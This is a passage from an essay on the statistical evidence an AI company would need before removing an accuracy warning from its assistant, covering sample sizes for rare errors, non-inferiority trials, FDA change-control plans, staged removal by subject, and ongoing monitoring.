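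Drug regulators use the same rule when a side effect never appears in a trial. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures, before or after extra training meant to make it safer. Both versions therefore get the same upper limit on their failure rate, about 1 in 670, and a test of this size cannot show whether the training helped.

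A test that allows no serious errors can also fail good models. A model that makes one serious error in every 50,000 answers would fail almost half the time. The company can make this less likely by grading more answers and allowing one or two errors, as long as it sets that limit beforehand.

| Serious errors allowed | Answers needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1 in 50,000 passes |
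|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,500 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87% |

Showing that a new version is safer than the old one is harder still. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. A clean result on 520 questions is 77 percent as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it is weak evidence for the lower rate. The test would need about 4,600 questions before a clean result was only a tenth as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

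### Independent answers and reliable grades

The rule of three assumes that the test answers are independent and resemble the ones users receive. Answers to thirty thousand versions of the same few hundred questions would not be independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test that asks several questions about each passage and found that accounting for the links between those questions tripled the margin of error. With links that strong, 30,000 answers would be equivalent to only about 3,200 independent ones, enough to support an upper limit of roughly 1 in 1,000.

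Errors also cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models many versions of school mathematics problems with different names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, roughly 82 percent of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. A test without that fraction would have made the model look far more reliable than it was.

The researchers used this clustering to cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. They sampled the troublesome inputs more often, then adjusted the results to reflect how common those inputs were. But they knew every correct answer and could list all the possible inputs, whereas nobody can list every health question that people might ask an assistant.

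Graders also have to recognize the errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a report of no harm. That advice applies here. If graders notice only 80 percent of serious errors, the company needs 37,500 clean answers instead of 30,000. At five minutes an answer, doctors would need 2,500 hours to grade 30,000 medical answers.

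Companies can use another AI model to grade answers more cheaply. OpenAI did this when it measured errors in GPT-5.2, according to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%*. But a grading model may rely on the same bad web page that misled the assistant, so doctors would still have to check a random sample of the answers it passed.

### A trial that takes the notice away

The least certain figure in the opening example is the half point of added checking, because no trial has measured it. The removal trial proposed earlier could measure it by hiding the notice from randomly chosen accounts.

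Suppose users with the notice check 10 percent of answers, and the company wants to detect a fall to 9 percent. It takes one random answer from each user, because several answers from the same person would not be independent. With the usual 5 percent two-sided test and an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall:

users per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) ÷ 0.01²

This comes to about 13,500, so 14,000 users per group would leave a little room.

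A starting rate of 10 percent is plausible. *The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) found that users checked facts in 8.7 percent of 9,830 longer conversations with Claude from a single week. That figure counts conversations rather than answers, and it leaves out anything people looked up elsewhere.

To justify removal, the company would need to set a non-inferiority margin before the test, as the FDA did for asthma inhalers. Here, the margin is the largest fall in checking that the company would accept. A margin of one percentage point requires about 14,000 users per group. But the notice in the example raises checking by only half a point, so removal could eliminate the whole increase and still pass. Preserving at least half of the increase requires a margin of a quarter of a point and about 226,000 users per group, which is still far fewer than the millions in each group of Chrome's experiment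 with company names.

Poor measurement makes a trial like this easier to pass. If the company's records capture only half of all checks, a one-point fall will look like a half-point fall. Some volunteers should therefore install a browser extension that records which sites they visit, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

Measuring harm takes much more data than measuring how often people check answers. If people check 10 percent of wrong answers and 60 percent of those checks succeed, they catch 6 percent of errors. If checking fell to 9 percent, they would catch 5.4 percent. To detect that difference, the company would need about 23,000 wrong answers per group. If 2 percent of answers are wrong, it would have to grade nearly 1.2 million answers per group to find that many.

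A smaller study could give volunteers answers that researchers know to be wrong, on subjects where a mistake would do no harm. Telling volunteers beforehand that some answers are false would itself warn them and could hide the notice's effect. Researchers could instead ask for consent in general terms and explain the errors afterwards. Nobody should plant false answers in the ordinary product.

The main trial should analyze new users separately, because regular users would dominate an overall average.

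### Why the evidence expires

A successful trial applies only to the version tested, and the next update may be worse. According to OpenAI figures reported by Aigazine, the share of answers with at least one major error rose from 7.3 percent for GPT-5 Thinking to 8.8 percent for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 5.8 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. A company that had removed its warning based on the first figure would soon have been running a less accurate model without a warning.

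The same model can have different published error rates. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives GPT-5 Thinking an error rate of 4.8 percent, not 7.3. The blogger Zvi complained in *GPT-5.6* that changes in method had made many of OpenAI's measurements impossible to compare with earlier ones. To find out whether an update is worse, the company has to run the same test on both versions.

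New tools, such as web search, can also make old evidence unreliable, and so can changes in what users ask. People who come to trust an assistant with recipes may start asking it about their medication, so the average answer could become riskier even if the model stayed the same.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose a company accepts any update that raises the error rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Ten accepted updates could then take the rate from 2 percent to 4 percent. Statisticians call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports simulations in which bio-creep happened regularly under approval rules that did not control the risk of accepting a worse version. Stricter rules limited it and still let through most of the useful updates. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning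 algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that the guarantees of such rules hold only if the data do not change over time.

### The FDA's scheme for planned changes

The FDA has a partial answer for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs new permission before it makes a significant change to a device. But it can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and the tests each one has to pass. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

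The FDA explained the scheme in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version in August 2025. To guard against the slow decline described above, the FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with the original device as well as the last version. If a change fails the preset criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the change. The device must also keep its intended use, and a significant change outside the plan will probably need new permission.

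In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) used the scheme to test their update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. They tested both versions on the same 300 patients, and their plan allowed the new version to be up to 10 percentage points worse. The new version detected 44.6 percent of cases and the original 41 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so the new version passed.

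The 10-point margin was generous, because a fall of that size from 41 percent would have meant missing almost a quarter of the cases that the original version detected. Both versions also missed more than half of all cases, so a version can do no worse than the original and still perform poorly.

An AI company could publish a similar plan when it removes its notice. The plan would list the tests for every update, and if a version failed, the company would have to hold it back or restore the notice. Fibresolve does one job, and doctors can usually confirm the diagnosis from a tissue sample, whereas an assistant answers questions on almost anything, and an update may replace the whole model. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a 2026 review, notes that the FDA's scheme does not permit unrestricted model replacement.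 An AI company should likewise use its plan for small updates and repeat the full set of tests for a new model.

The FDA's scheme also leaves important details open. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither American nor European rules specify which measurements should lead a manufacturer to withdraw an update, or how bad those measurements have to be. The European Union's AI Act lets companies make some pre-planned changes without a new assessment, but the EU has no full equivalent of the FDA's plans.

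### Removing the notice by subject and severity

The company could remove the notice in stages, starting with subjects where mistakes do little harm and people discover them quickly, such as suggestions for a party game. Medicine, law and personal finance would come last. Within a subject, it could also separate questions by how much damage a wrong answer might do, so an answer about the history of aspirin would lose the notice long before one about the dose for a child.

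Each subject needs its own evidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, says that the rule of three also applies to subgroups such as age groups. If a test of 30,000 answers includes 3,000 about medicine, and none of those 3,000 has a serious error, the test supports a limit of only 1 in 1,000 for medicine.

Companies already publish some results by subject. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5 percent fewer false claims than an earlier model on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. That is a large improvement, but a relative figure does not show how many errors remain.

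Software can also make mistakes when sorting questions. Someone who asks whether grapefruit is good for breakfast may be taking a drug that interacts with it, and the software could easily classify the question as cooking. The company would have to measure how often the software misclassifies dangerous questions, and test whether people assume that an answer without a notice has been verified, as happened with untagged headlines.

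### Monitoring and bringing the notice back

After the removal, the company should keep the notice for a small random group of users. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, shows why such a comparison group is useful. The researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients who received the drug, but they expected some to have liver problems regardless of the drug, so they included similar patients who had not received it. Similarly, if users check answers less after the notice is removed, it might only be because everyone has become more relaxed about AI.

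The company should decide beforehand what would bring the notice back. The thresholds here are illustrative.

| What the company monitors | When the notice returns |
|---|---|
| Serious errors in a random sample of answers | The estimated rate exceeds 1 in 10,000 |
| Checking, compared with users who still have the notice | The fall exceeds the margin set for the trial |
| A new model or tool | The company releases it before it has passed the tests |
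| Reports of serious injury | Investigators link an injury to a wrong answer in that subject |

If the company tested for a problem every week at the usual 5 percent level, it would have about a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the weekly results were independent. Frequent tests therefore need a stricter threshold. The company can still tolerate more false alarms than it could before removing the notice, because restoring a line of text for a few weeks does little damage.

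The system developed by Afdideh and colleagues has one check for whether to release an update and a separate alarm for the version people are already using. Without that alarm, a company could reject a bad update and overlook that the current version has also become unsafe. In a test with hospital data, the system reliably detected that patients came from a different hospital once it had batches of about 500, with no false alarms. But it looked only for changes in the patients' data, so an equivalent system for an assistant would miss a change in the law that made an old answer wrong if people kept asking the same question.

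Companies can also try to predict rare problems. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to use a small test to estimate how often a failure will occur across a much larger set of questions, and suggests updating the forecast as real use continues. The forecasts depend on future questions resembling past ones, so they are more useful for deciding where to look for errors than for replacing a large test.

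### Who should run the tests

The company has to run the removal trial because it controls the screen and holds the records. It also has an interest in the result, especially if it has already told investors or customers that its assistant is reliable. Fibresolve's developers had a similar interest when they tested their own update, but they had to follow a plan that the FDA had reviewed.

An outside body could do the same for an assistant. It would approve the margin and the list of serious errors before the trial, choose which answers to audit, and hire specialists who would grade them without knowing which version produced each answer. The company would have to publish the result even if it decided to keep the notice. Otherwise it could run several trials and report only the one that passed.

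The outside body could work with totals and a sample of conversations, so it would not need access to everyone's. The company would first remove names and other personal details from the sample, although health questions can identify people even without a name.

### Is it worth the cost?

This testing costs far more than displaying a line of text. A company could reasonably prefer to keep the notice forever than to pay doctors for 2,500 hours to prove that users can do without it.

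Some of this testing would take less work than it seems. A company that already tests software changes on randomly chosen accounts could hide the warning from some of them with little extra work. Companies also run large evaluations before new releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* estimates how often the model would produce forbidden content, based on real conversations with the users' identities removed. A company could adapt that process to count serious factual errors. Its most challenging tests would be unsuitable because, as OpenAI warns in *GPT-5.6 August Update*, error rates on such tests do not represent average use.

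Testing is also much easier to justify if the company wants to replace the notice with a confidence signal. In the opening example, that change caught hundreds more errors per million answers, and the company would have to test the signal anyway. If the company only wants a tidier screen, the objection is mostly right. A company that finds the tests too expensive in that case should keep the notice.
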